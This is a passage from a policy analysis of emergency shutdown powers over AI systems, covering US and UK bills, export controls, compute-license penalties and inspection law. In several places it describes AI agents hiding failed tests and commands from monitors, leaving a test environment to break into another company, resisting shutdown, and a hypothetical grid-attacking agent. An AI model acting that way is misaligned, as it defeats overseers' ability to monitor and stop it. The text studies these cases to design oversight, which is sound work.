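Only one of these requires harm. That is sensible for an emergency power, since there may be little time to act once a model has started to resist shutdown. But a coding agent that hid a failed test from its monitor would also seem to qualify, so the department might have legal grounds for an order fairly often.

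The trigger is narrow in that the incident must already have occurred, so a credible warning that a model is about to escape would not be enough. The act also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing."

That exclusion may apply to the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test of hacking ability and involved a model OpenAI had not released. But the act might still cover the break-in, because it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. It is also unclear whether an unreleased model is exempt if the company already qualifies because of another product. Congress should settle both points, because a company's most capable models are usually still in testing. The draft on Lieu's website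 is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, so its drafters probably did not have this case in mind.

### From throttling to full shutdown

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from producing output, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. CISA would have 90 days to write the rules. When it did, it would have to consider requiring a graduated response, with measures that match the severity and urgency of the risk:

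1. Slow the system down, limit who can use it or give it less computing power.
2. Disable or restrict one of its capabilities.
3. Suspend it.
4. Shut it down.

The list also includes moving work that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version, and CISA would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. CISA would only have to consider these points, so the final rules might contain no graduated steps. Oddly, CISA's voluntary standards on how to shut a system down would be due after 180 days, three months after the binding rules.

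A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. Before issuing an order, Homeland Security would have to consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that an incident had occurred. Homeland Security would not have to show that the company had tried to stop the system and failed. The order would have to be proportionate and could include any of the actions the company must be able to take.

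The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and its operating data, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. Investigators may need the weights to study the model. Homeland Security would check compliance through an audit, remote data or a site inspection, and report the order to Congress.

A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to keep obeying the order in the meantime. The department would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The act sets no expiration date for orders and offers no compensation for mistaken ones.

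### Whether a company would obey

Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, this is a severe penalty:

- Revenue at the threshold: $500 million ÷ 365 = about $1.4 million a day
- Revenue that matches the maximum fine: $20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion a year

A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from one system would lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in fines for leaving it on, and the fines would come only after notice and a hearing. The department could also ask the attorney general to seek a court order, which is probably the stronger threat, but getting one would take time.

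The act's clause on minor violations is a more serious weakness. If a technical defect causes a violation and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, the act treats the violation as never having happened. A broken shutdown control looks very much like a technical defect. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026, and a covered company in the same position could apparently avoid a fine by repairing the control within 30 days. A reactor operator, by comparison, gets seven days to repair a pump. The 30-day allowance is reasonable for a late form, but it should not apply to the shutdown mechanism.

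### What a cloud operator would owe

A company that only rents out chips or buildings would probably have no duties under the act, because it doesn't operate the AI system or offer it to anyone. At Abilene, an order would go to OpenAI, and Oracle and Crusoe would have no duty to act on it.

Cloud companies that resell other firms' models are a harder case, since "hosted service" describes what they do. A company that earned $500 million a year from a covered model would need its own way to stop that model. This would be useful because a developer may not control every copy its partners run.

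The gap matters most when the developer's controls have failed or an intruder has taken them over. In that case, the people who can still cut the network links or the power work for the operator, and Homeland Security could only ask for their help. It might try to use its annual rules to define operators as covered companies, but courts could object that Congress wrote the act for companies that provide AI systems. A facility license would solve this by requiring operators to obey halt orders as a condition of running the site.

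### Support and prospects

Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that two AI safety groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill. The alliance's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, argued that no current law guarantees companies can shut down their most powerful models.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it fails, he could reintroduce it from a stronger position, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18 and will control the House from January.

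### Britain's bill

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend existing rules on essential services to data centers, companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. As introduced in November 2025, it covered data centers with a rated computing load of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if the owner uses the site only for itself. Seven racks like those at Fairwater draw about 1 megawatt, so the bill would cover nearly every commercial site a frontier developer might want to use. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, proposed letting the communications regulator, Ofcom, add smaller sites if an incident there could seriously affect the economy or daily life, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

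These rules do not amount to a license because, unlike the owner of a large site in Singapore, an operator would not need permission to open. But it would have to take appropriate security measures, answer regulators' questions and admit inspectors. The reporting deadlines are much shorter than those in the American bill. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), a company would have 24 hours to give first notice of a significant incident and 72 hours to send a fuller report, and would then have to warn the customers likely to have been harmed. A security breach would count even if it had not yet disrupted any service.

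Ministers could also direct a regulated company to act when they considered this necessary for national security and proportionate. In the original version, a company that defied such a direction could be fined £17 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. Fines on that scale could frighten even the largest operators. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined $5 billion, as much as 250 days of fines at the highest American rate.

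In August the government proposed another power, aimed at suppliers. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reports that ministers could order companies, including data centers, to restrict a supplier's products or to disable or remove installed equipment. The government would have to name the company that received the order but not the supplier, and could forbid the company to discuss the order.

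### Alex Sobel's amendment

A national security direction might be broad enough to make a data center switch off an AI system. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, wanted an explicit power to order this, and preparations for using it. Eleven other members, one an independent and the rest from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, supported his new clause 12 (NC12).

The clause, published as Sobel's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would have allowed regulations that let a minister shut down either a whole data center or an AI system running there. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

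- Someone or something had compromised the security or operation of a network that the bill protects.
- An AI system used or deployed by a data center had caused this or contributed to it.
- The result was a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

This threshold is much higher than the American one. A model that hid something from its monitor would not have met it unless the deception had helped to compromise a protected network and put essential services, national security or many lives at risk. But the minister could have acted before any deaths or blackouts. The AI system would not have had to act on its own, so a foreign hacker using a model as a tool could also have triggered the power.

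NC12's best idea was to make operators prepare for an order by installing the equipment needed to carry it out, setting up a secure channel for receiving it and holding regular exercises. Ignoring these requirements would have been a crime. Officials who reasonably believed that an operator was breaking them, or was about to, could have closed the premises or turned off the systems themselves. After a halt, the operator would have had to report what happened and take steps to prevent a repeat before reopening the data center.

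The minister would have had to explain an order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. The clause also required a report every six months on possible causes of such an emergency, including AI systems that escape human oversight.

The clause had two drafting problems. First, it counted an AI system as used or deployed only if the system was available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. It would not have covered a model that a developer kept for its own research, and such a model might not be covered in the United States either. Second, the High Court could have awarded compensation to an operator after officials stepped in to enforce the rules, but the clause did not provide for compensating an operator that obeyed at once. It would be better to treat the operator that obeys at least as well.

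### The British government's answer

The government had already resisted singling out AI. In February 2026, when members of parliament proposed AI-specific incident reporting, the minister replied that this would put "undue priority" on one source of risk and called the bill "technology-agnostic" (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*). NC12 apparently never became part of the bill, since members of the House of Lords were still calling for an AI kill switch in September (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

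The minister's argument works better for reporting than for shutdowns. A hospital should report a serious breach whoever caused it. But stopping an AI system that is spreading between sites requires controls that a data center wouldn't need against an ordinary hacker, and staff have to install them and practice using them beforehand.

By October the government had partly changed its mind. Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that ministers were considering how the bill could protect against the loss of control of AI, for example through reports of near misses. He also announced plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, but he didn't propose a power to shut down data centers.

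A week later, on October 19, the government put forward an amendment meant to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The detailed rules would follow after consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. A foreign developer could be covered merely because a British energy company used its model.

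Smith worries that developers will respond by keeping their best models out of Britain. She cites research that found companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain, and 11 percent in the European Union, compared with the United States. Those figures reflect existing rules and don't predict the effect of a rarely used emergency power, but they do show that developers sometimes hold models back from a market.

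The bill was close to becoming law in early December. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on December 7. Even if the bill passes, many of its duties will need further regulations before they take effect, according to Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

### The June 2026 export controls

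The American government has already halted two frontier models without a kill switch law. In June 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method let users get the model to find software security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them.

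The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so Americans lost access too. Commerce later lifted the controls. An October 2026 article in Lawfare, a legal publication, dates the models' withdrawal to June 12 and their return to July 1. It argues that the United States now has a licensing system for AI models in practice, although the president's executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

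The episode shows that the government can act quickly with existing powers, but also that an export rule is badly suited to ordering a halt. Export rules govern who receives a technology, so one would be a poor way to stop a model that was escaping from a data center in Texas. Companies also had no published test for when a flaw in a model's safeguards would lead to a ban, so no developer could have known in advance what to fix.

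Neither proposed law would have allowed this halt on the facts Anthropic described. Nobody had reported that the model was pursuing its own goals or resisting shutdown, and there was no compromised network in Britain. Whether the laws should have allowed it depends on how dangerous the flaw was. If any user can get a serious cyberweapon from a model, waiting for an incident seems reckless. A law could add a separate trigger for such cases, with a higher standard of evidence.

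### How the powers compare

| | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 | June 2026 export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident, often without any harm | A compromised network and a catastrophic risk | A way around a model's safeguards, by Anthropic's account |
| Evidence | Homeland Security's determination, after consulting two other officials | Reasonable grounds to believe | No published test |
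| Who must act | The company offering the AI system | The data center | The developer |
| Time limit on the halt | None | None, but the site must fix the causes before it reopens | None; it lasted 19 days |
| Appeal | Petition within 48 hours, answer within five days; a federal appeals court | The High Court, if officials step in to enforce | Largely exempt from ordinary court review |
| Compensation | None | Possible in the High Court, in the same cases | None |

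The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model act would have combined emergency powers with permits. This combination has a practical advantage over both newer proposals, because the agency issuing the permits would already know which companies held a dangerous model and which machines could run it.

### One emergency under both laws

Suppose Harrow, an AI developer with $2 billion in annual revenue from its main model, sells an agent that schedules repairs for electricity companies. The agent runs at Prairie Compute's site in Texas and at a data center near London. One day it starts turning off alarms at power companies in both countries and hiding its commands from Harrow's monitors. Harrow tries to stop it, but the shutdown software doesn't respond.

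If the Kill Switch Act were in force, the concealment alone would be a covered incident. Harrow could wait 15 days to report it, though the power companies would presumably raise the alarm sooner. Homeland Security would make its two consultations and order Harrow to shut down the agent. Harrow would want to obey but couldn't, because its shutdown software has a technical defect. Because the defect is technical, Harrow might not face a fine if it repaired the software within 30 days.

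Prairie Compute can disconnect the machines in seconds, but it has received no order and may worry that Harrow will sue over the interruption. It would probably help anyway, because few companies would let a runaway agent attack the power grid to protect a contract. Still, a government shouldn't have to rely on voluntary help in an emergency.

If Parliament had passed NC12 and ministers had written the regulations, the British power company would have to notify its regulator within 24 hours. A minister with reasonable grounds to fear widespread blackouts could then send an order through the secure channel to the data center near London. Its staff would have practiced the procedure and could stop the agent without Harrow's help. If they refused, officials might be able to go in and turn off the machines.

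But the same agent would still be running in Texas and could keep sending commands to British power companies. The minister would have to direct those companies to disconnect from it, or ask the US government to intervene. The headline of Kelly's article makes a related point, that a kill switch solves only half the problem while British firms depend on foreign technology.

The two approaches would work better together. An order should go to the developer, who knows where the copies are, and to every operator running a copy, who can stop it if the developer can't. Governments would also need to agree in advance on whom to call in each other's countries.

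### Delay and misuse

The strongest case for a quick order is that a thief can act faster than a government. A thief with a fast connection could copy a large model's weights in a few hours. Even consulting two other departments could take longer than that, and if officials had to convince a judge first, the order would often come after the weights had been stolen.

The fear of misuse is also reasonable. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, overstates it by warning that the American bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim," since the bill requires an incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress. But the bar for an incident is low enough for a hostile official to abuse. The official giving the order would serve in the president's cabinet, and the order could cover individual accounts that the department had identified as a risk. An administration could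 use a minor fault in a model as grounds to cut off a critic, who might wait months for a court to restore access.

Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. In February, a British minister told a committee that Parliament would be able to scrutinize the bill's security directions even if the government had to redact them. But according to a later letter, Parliament would normally receive copies, and the government could use other forms of scrutiny when national security prevented this (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A small committee of members with security clearance could read such directions in full, and the same arrangement would suit an American halt order based on secret evidence.

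Both risks depend heavily on how long the halt lasts. Stopping 100,000 chips for 72 hours wastes about $14.4 million of computing at $2 per chip-hour, plus whatever the operator's customers lose. That loss is unpleasant but tolerable for the operator of a site that cost billions. A halt of several months could ruin a company, which would make the power to order one tempting to abuse.

A compute license could therefore allow one authorized official to order a halt of up to 72 hours on reasonable grounds. The official would have to give written reasons immediately. Extending the halt would require evidence of continuing danger and approval from a judge, who could hear secret evidence in private. A second order based on the same facts would also need a judge's approval, because officials could otherwise issue a new one every three days.

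The government should compensate operators for halts that turn out to be unjustified, even if they obeyed without complaint. The money should come from a general government fund, because officials might hesitate in a real emergency if it came from their agency's own budget. Publishing each payment would give Congress and voters a simple way to notice if the agency kept ordering unjustified halts.

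## Fines, restrictions, suspension and revocation

A halt order can stop an immediate danger, but many violations are less urgent. An operator might skip shutdown tests for months or leave its customer files incomplete. Closing a whole site for such violations would be disproportionate, and the operator would know it, so an agency that could only issue warnings or revoke the license would mostly issue warnings.

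In 1992 Congress gave American bank regulators their most severe penalty, the power to revoke the charter of a bank convicted of money laundering. They did not use it in the next 32 years, according to American Banker's *The anti-money-laundering lever that regulators have never used*. Bank and nuclear regulators have achieved more with intermediate measures, though they have often taken them late.

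### Peach Bottom

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tried milder penalties before it shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In June 1986 it fined the owner, Philadelphia Electric, $200,000 for repeated errors by reactor operators, and wrote to the chief executive about the staff's complacency, NRC records show. On March 24, 1987, the agency heard that operators were sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the plant's only running reactor shut down within 36 hours, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987).

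To restart the plant, the company had to identify the causes and get the NRC's approval for a plan to correct them. The NRC blamed managers as well as operators, because the managers had failed to notice and fix the problem. In October 1987 it put off reviewing the company's reorganization plan, which ignored weaknesses at headquarters, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The company revised its restart plan in April 1988, and a year later the commissioners voted 3–0 to lift the shutdown order. The plant then had to work through a technical checklist for several months, with inspectors watching, before it could run at full power (Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*).

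The agency also proposed fining the company $1.25 million and 33 operators $500 to $1,000 each. These were its first fines on individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. Three Mile Island Alert put the cost of replacement electricity during the shutdown at about $5 million a month. At that rate, two years would cost $120 million, almost 100 times the company's fine.

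### Davis-Besse

In 2001 the NRC told nuclear plants including Davis-Besse in Ohio to check for cracks in the tubes that pass through the reactor's lid. The inspection was due by the end of the year, but the agency let Davis-Besse wait until a maintenance shutdown scheduled for 2002, CBS News reported. On March 5, 2002, workers found that corrosion had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid. There was no accident, but one of the three barriers between the fuel and the environment had nearly failed, according to the NRC.

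The plant's operator, a subsidiary of FirstEnergy, later admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly lied to the NRC to keep the reactor running past December 31. It paid $28 million in a settlement with the Justice Department and could not pass the cost on to its customers (EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC*). The NRC also fined the company $5.45 million, the largest fine in the agency's history, and barred an engineer from nuclear work for five years. According to the trade magazine ISHN, the repairs took two years and cost $600 million, about 18 times the two penalties combined.

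The Government Accountability Office concluded that the process for allowing the delay "lacked credibility" and recommended that the NRC write guidance on when to shut a plant down, but the NRC disagreed (GAO 2004). A compute law should specify when machines must stop. If an operator wants more time for a safety repair, the licensing agency's own inspectors should first check the operator's evidence, and the affected machines should stop at the original deadline unless the agency approves an extension in writing.

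### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo employees, under pressure to meet sales quotas, opened many accounts without customers' permission. On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond the $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017. The bank could keep taking deposits and making loans, and it agreed to replace four directors within the year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018).

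The bank had to improve its governance and risk management and have outsiders review the changes. The Fed then made its own assessment and lifted the cap on June 3, 2025 (Federal Reserve (2025)). It ended the rest of the order in March 2026, after a second outside review and evidence that the changes were working.

Wells Fargo expected the cap to reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million. It planned to cut corporate deposits and trading assets to make room for growth in its main business, according to the Oman Observer's *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over scandal* (2018). The cap therefore affected a minority of its customers.

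### TD Bank

On October 10, 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to breaking related rules. For almost a decade, its executives had kept budgets flat, including the budget for catching money launderers, while regulators and the bank's own auditors warned them about gaps in that work. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024).

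The penalties came to about $3.09 billion. Prosecutors based the largest part on a law that allows a fine of $500,000 for every day a bank lacks a working anti-laundering program. They had never before sought the maximum, according to Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus on Banks' Anti-Money Laundering* (2024). Counting from the start of January 2014 to the end of October 2023 gives:

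- 3,591 days × $500,000 = about $1.8 billion
- less 20 percent for partial cooperation = about $1.44 billion

The actual criminal fine was $1.43 billion. A modest daily fine can therefore become enormous if it accrues from the day the violation begins rather than the day officials notice it.

The OCC, which charters national banks, also capped the assets of TD's two US banks at their September 2024 level, about $434 billion. If the banks miss the deadline for required fixes, the OCC can make them cut their assets by up to 7 percent, or about $30 billion, and by up to another 7 percent for each further year. They need the OCC's consent to open a branch. Before paying dividends, the board must justify to the OCC how much it is spending on the fixes, according to the OCC's *Fact Sheet* (2024).

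BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026) reports that TD spent $561 million on the repairs in 2026 and expects to finish its planned work in 2027. The OCC's order improves on the Wells Fargo cap because it specifies the consequences TD could face for further delay.

### A ladder for compute operators

The table adapts these penalties to a compute license. The deadlines are only examples.

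| Step | Trigger | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A minor violation, such as a late chip inventory | Correct it within 14 days |
| Plan to fix | A missed deadline in the notice, or a serious weakness | Carry out a plan the agency has approved |
| Daily fine | A missed deadline in the plan | The fine stops when inspectors confirm the repair |
| Ban on adding chips or customers | 30 days of fines, or growth that has outrun security | Finish the repair and pass an outside review |
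| Added monitoring | False or missing records | Six months of records that match the power meters |
| Suspension of part of the site | A danger limited to certain halls, such as a weight store with no working traffic monitor | Pass a test, then restart in stages under inspection |
| Change of management | Executives hid a serious problem or ignored it | Replacements pass the fitness test |
| Revocation | A secret training run, defiance of a halt order, or failure of the earlier steps | A new application, with new owners or after several years |

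The agency should be free to skip steps, as the NRC did when it shut down Peach Bottom a week after the first report. It could also combine them, as regulators did when they imposed fines, an asset cap and two outside monitors on TD Bank on the same day.

Personal penalties would make executives take the early steps more seriously, but only if the agency enforces them. The OCC sought $18.5 million from three former Wells Fargo executives and settled for $150,000, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*.

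### How a growth cap would work

Under a cap, an operator could keep serving its existing customers with its existing chips. It would lose any new business that those chips couldn't handle, and its shareholders would bear most of the cost. Because rival AI sites are growing quickly, the pressure would build faster than it did on Wells Fargo, which stayed profitable under its cap for more than seven years.

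A cap on an operator's growth should limit total computing power. If it limited the number of chips, the operator could grow by replacing old chips with faster ones. The cap should also cover affiliated companies, because the operator could otherwise expand through them. TD's asset cap, by contrast, applies only to its US retail bank, according to Banking Dive. Wells Fargo planned to push out some corporate deposits to make room under its cap, and a capped compute operator might similarly drop small customers in favor of a large one. The license could forbid the operator to end existing contracts early for that reason.

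If a thief can reach the model weights today, the agency has to suspend the affected machines, because a cap does nothing about an existing danger.

### A fine of $1 million a day

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips at the Colossus data centers, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). SpaceX's daily revenue from that contract would be:

$1.25 billion × 12 ÷ 365 = about $41 million

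A fine of $1 million a day would take 2.4 percent of Anthropic's daily payment to SpaceX under their earlier terms. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, found newer terms in Anthropic's October filing. Under these, the payments come to about $3.1 billion a month, or $102 million a day, once SpaceX delivers everything, and the same fine would take about 1 percent.

If a repair required the operator to switch off a tenth of the original cluster for 30 days, the operator would lose about $123 million in rent. Ignoring the problem for those 30 days would cost $30 million in fines, so the operator would save about $93 million by breaking the rules.

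A fine of 20 percent of the site's revenue would be about $8.2 million a day, or $247 million over the same period, so the repair would be cheaper than the fine. If a company uses its own chips and collects no rent, the agency could base the fine on what the chips would earn on the market. The Constitution may limit the size of fines an agency can impose by itself, so the law might have to let a court set the largest ones.

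### What happens after revocation

After a license is revoked, the site still holds valuable models and working chips. The security conditions should therefore bind the owner until inspectors confirm that no model weights are left. Otherwise, the site would become an easier target while its staff were looking for other jobs.

Customers need time to move if a license is revoked. SpaceX's contract with Anthropic originally let either side leave with 90 days' notice (SpaceX filing, quoted in Willison 2026). A revocation that took effect after 90 days would give customers as much warning as that contract did. The operator would not be allowed to take new work during that time. If the site were too dangerous to run for 90 days, the agency could suspend it at once and allow customers only to retrieve their data.

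**Stored weights** usually belong to the customer. Google keeps ownership of its models and data at SpaceX's sites, according to The Dallas Express. Customers should be able to move their weights in encrypted form to another licensed site. Inspectors would then watch the operator erase its copies. If the agency suspected a customer of taking part in the violation, it could keep a sealed copy as evidence. An operator's own models would also need a new licensed site.

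After a license is revoked, the owner could sell the facility's chips only to buyers the agency approves, with each serial number checked against the inventory. Without these controls, revocation could scatter hundreds of thousands of chips among small sites that are harder to monitor.

A temporary manager would avoid much of this disruption. The agency could appoint another licensed operator to run the site while the owner looked for a buyer. The owner would keep the property and the profits, less the manager's fee, but would lose control of the machines. Regulators use a similar arrangement for failed banks. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation ran its business through a temporary bank and sold the deposits and loans to a competitor later that month.

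The manager would need the passwords, maintenance contracts and staff from the first day. A license could require every operator to keep a handover plan and to test it with the backup operator once a year.

### Operators that are too important to close

Revocation may not be a believable threat against the largest operators because too many others depend on them. In September 2026, SpaceX announced a hosting deal worth $1.11 billion a month from December 1, according to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026). Its existing customers include Google, which described its own contract as "bridge capacity" (The Decoder's *SpaceX signs $920 million per month deal with Google*). If even Google is short of chips, customers of a closed site would struggle to find replacement capacity, whereas Philadelphia Electric could buy electricity elsewhere.

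A regulator may be reluctant to impose a penalty if it fears the consequences, as in banking. Daniel Stipano, a former OCC official, told American Banker that a hearing on revoking a significant bank's charter could disrupt the wider financial system. Banks have avoided such hearings by settling or by pleading guilty to crimes that don't trigger one. Warren (2024), a US senator, argues that prosecutors designed TD's plea to avoid a hearing. A conviction for money laundering would have forced the OCC to hold one, but a conviction for *conspiring* to launder money did not. The parent company pleaded guilty to other offenses that could have led to a hearing if the bank itself had committed them.

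Warren's account of the charges is convincing, though a hearing would not have required the OCC to close the bank. For a compute license, the licensing agency's own findings should be enough to start revocation, so that a plea bargain can't prevent it.

Licensing each site separately would be better than promising to be tough, because the agency could close the worst sites without touching the others. Large customers could also have to show how they would keep essential services running if their main site closed. They would have to pay for some spare capacity, which is expensive while chips are scarce.

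The most promising approach is to revoke the company's license but keep the machines running. When Riggs Bank pleaded guilty in 2005 to breaking anti-laundering rules, PNC, a larger bank, had already agreed to buy it. Customers of a compute site could likewise keep using the chips under a temporary manager and then a new owner. Revocation would still be a severe threat to the old owner, because a forced sale of a site worth tens of billions of dollars could bring a low price.

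Selling the site after a revocation works only if another company can afford and run it. The most likely buyers of a very large site are the owner's biggest competitors, so each revocation could leave the industry with fewer operators and make the next revocation harder to carry out. The agency could favor buyers other than the few largest operators, or keep a temporary manager in place for a year or two while the owner sells the site in parts.

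## Constitutional limits on inspection and on restricting compute

An operator facing a large fine or the loss of its license may challenge the law in court, and the US Constitution gives it several possible arguments. The best-developed argument concerns inspections. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and since 1967 the Supreme Court has applied it to safety inspectors in commercial buildings. An inspector generally needs a warrant unless the owner consents or there is an emergency.

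An inspection warrant is easier to get than a criminal one because the agency needs no evidence of a violation. It can instead show a judge that the site is due for inspection under a reasonable plan, such as one based on the time since the last inspection.

### The exception for closely regulated industries

Some industries are so heavily regulated that inspectors can enter without a warrant. This exception began with liquor, according to *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), a Tenth Circuit ruling about a Kansas dog kennel. In *Colonnade* (1970), federal agents broke the lock on a caterer's liquor storeroom. The Supreme Court held that Congress could authorize liquor inspections without a warrant, because governments had supervised the trade since before the Fourth Amendment existed. The government still lost, because the law only let it fine an owner who refused entry, not force its way in.

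Gun dealers had no such history, but in *Biswell* (1972) the Court extended the exception to them. It reasoned that surprise visits were essential, and that a dealer who accepts a federal license knows inspectors will come. In *Barlow's* (1978) the Court refused to extend the exception to workplace safety inspections, which covered nearly every business in the country.

The current test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987). Police had entered a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, copied down vehicle identification numbers and found stolen cars. The Court upheld the search because junkyards were closely regulated and the state's law met three further requirements:

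1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary for the rules to work.
3. The law does the job of a warrant, by telling owners to expect inspections for defined purposes and by limiting inspectors' discretion.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made the exception for closely regulated industries harder to use. Los Angeles police could demand a hotel's guest register on the spot and arrest an owner who refused. The Court ruled that the owner must first have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. It noted that it had found only four such industries in 45 years: liquor, guns, mines and junkyards. Little, in *Opinion analysis*, read the 5–4 decision as restricting the exception.

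### Whether data centers would qualify

The Tenth Circuit considers an industry's history of warrantless inspections, how extensive and intrusive its regulation is, whether other jurisdictions have similar rules, and how dangerous the industry would be if it were unregulated.

Data centers have little history of close regulation, though regulation is increasing quickly. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) reports almost 400 new bills in Congress and the state legislatures in the year to August 2026. New York has imposed a statewide moratorium on the largest sites, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*. In early December, Representative Debbie Dingell introduced a bill for a federal permitting system, but its permits would depend largely on developers paying for power, water and infrastructure (Edwards,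 2026, *New data center bill would shield households from higher electricity, water bills*). Rules of this kind give an operator no reason to expect inspectors in its server halls. In *Patel*, the Court gave little weight to hotels' licenses, taxes and sanitary standards for a similar reason.

The better argument for surprise inspections is that frontier compute is dangerous. In a 1981 case about mines, the Supreme Court reasoned that it would be absurd to exempt a hazardous industry from such inspections just because it was new, and gave nuclear power as an example. Congress could strengthen the comparison to nuclear power by making detailed findings about theft of model weights and loss of control, since the Court relied on congressional findings in *Biswell*.

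An inspection clause alone probably can't make an industry closely regulated, but other license conditions can help. In *Burger*, the Court found junkyards closely regulated partly because they needed a license, had to keep records and faced penalties for breaking the rules. A license that required security standards, chip inventories and shutdown tests would therefore support inspections better than a law that only authorized inspections.

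Courts may also treat frontier compute facilities separately from other data centers. The Tenth Circuit cites a 2023 case in which another appeals court refused to group charter fishing boats with commercial fishing. The government had required the boats to transmit their location continuously, which appeared to the court to be a search. A requirement to send live power readings or job records to a licensing agency could face the same challenge, even if no inspector entered the building.

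### An unannounced visit to Prairie Compute

Suppose inspectors without a warrant arrive at the imaginary Texas site at 2 a.m. to count chips, read the job log and run a shutdown drill. If a court accepts the site as closely regulated, the government should easily meet *Burger*'s first requirement. It would have to show that stolen or uncontrolled models are dangerous and that regulating these sites reduces the danger.

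It is harder to prove that inspecting without a warrant is necessary. While an inspector gets a warrant, an operator can end a forbidden job within a minute, call in extra guards or warn the night shift about a drill, though it can't hide 100,000 chips or build a missing wall. But a judge can issue a warrant without telling the operator, so inspectors could get one first and still arrive unannounced. In the Kansas case, the Tenth Circuit wanted evidence from practice that such warrants wouldn't work.

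Tamper-evident logs give the agency better security, but they further weaken the government's legal argument because they reduce the need to seize records at once.

To meet the third requirement, the law should specify how often inspectors will come, what they can examine and how they choose sites. A court might strike down a clause that allowed inspections "at any time, for any purpose". Mine inspections survived a constitutional challenge partly because the statute required a set number of visits a year. A resident inspector's regular presence should also be easier to defend than an official's unexplained choice of whom to search.

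The safest law would work even if the warrant exception doesn't apply. Four surprise visits a year to each of 100 sites would require at most 400 warrants a year, or about eight a week. For records, the agency could issue a subpoena, and an operator that objected could ask an administrative judge to review it before facing any penalty. *Patel* allows officers to guard records during that review if they suspect tampering. Getting warrants would take the agency some time, but far less than years of litigation over whether it could inspect at all.

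### What consent can cure

Congress might try to avoid the constitutional limits on inspection by treating acceptance of a license as consent to every inspection. Kansas did this with kennels, and Scott Johnson, who trains bird dogs at his home, sued. The Tenth Circuit let him pursue his claim that the state had made his license depend on giving up a constitutional right, but it did not decide whether the claim was correct.

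A clause of this kind can show that an operator knew inspections were coming, which helps under *Biswell*, but it probably can't make an otherwise unreasonable inspection program constitutional. Voluntary consent when inspectors arrive, which most businesses give, does permit an inspection. But Crusoe's consent to a tour of the Abilene buildings wouldn't necessarily cover OpenAI's private files on the machines inside, so the agency should get separate authority to inspect those files.

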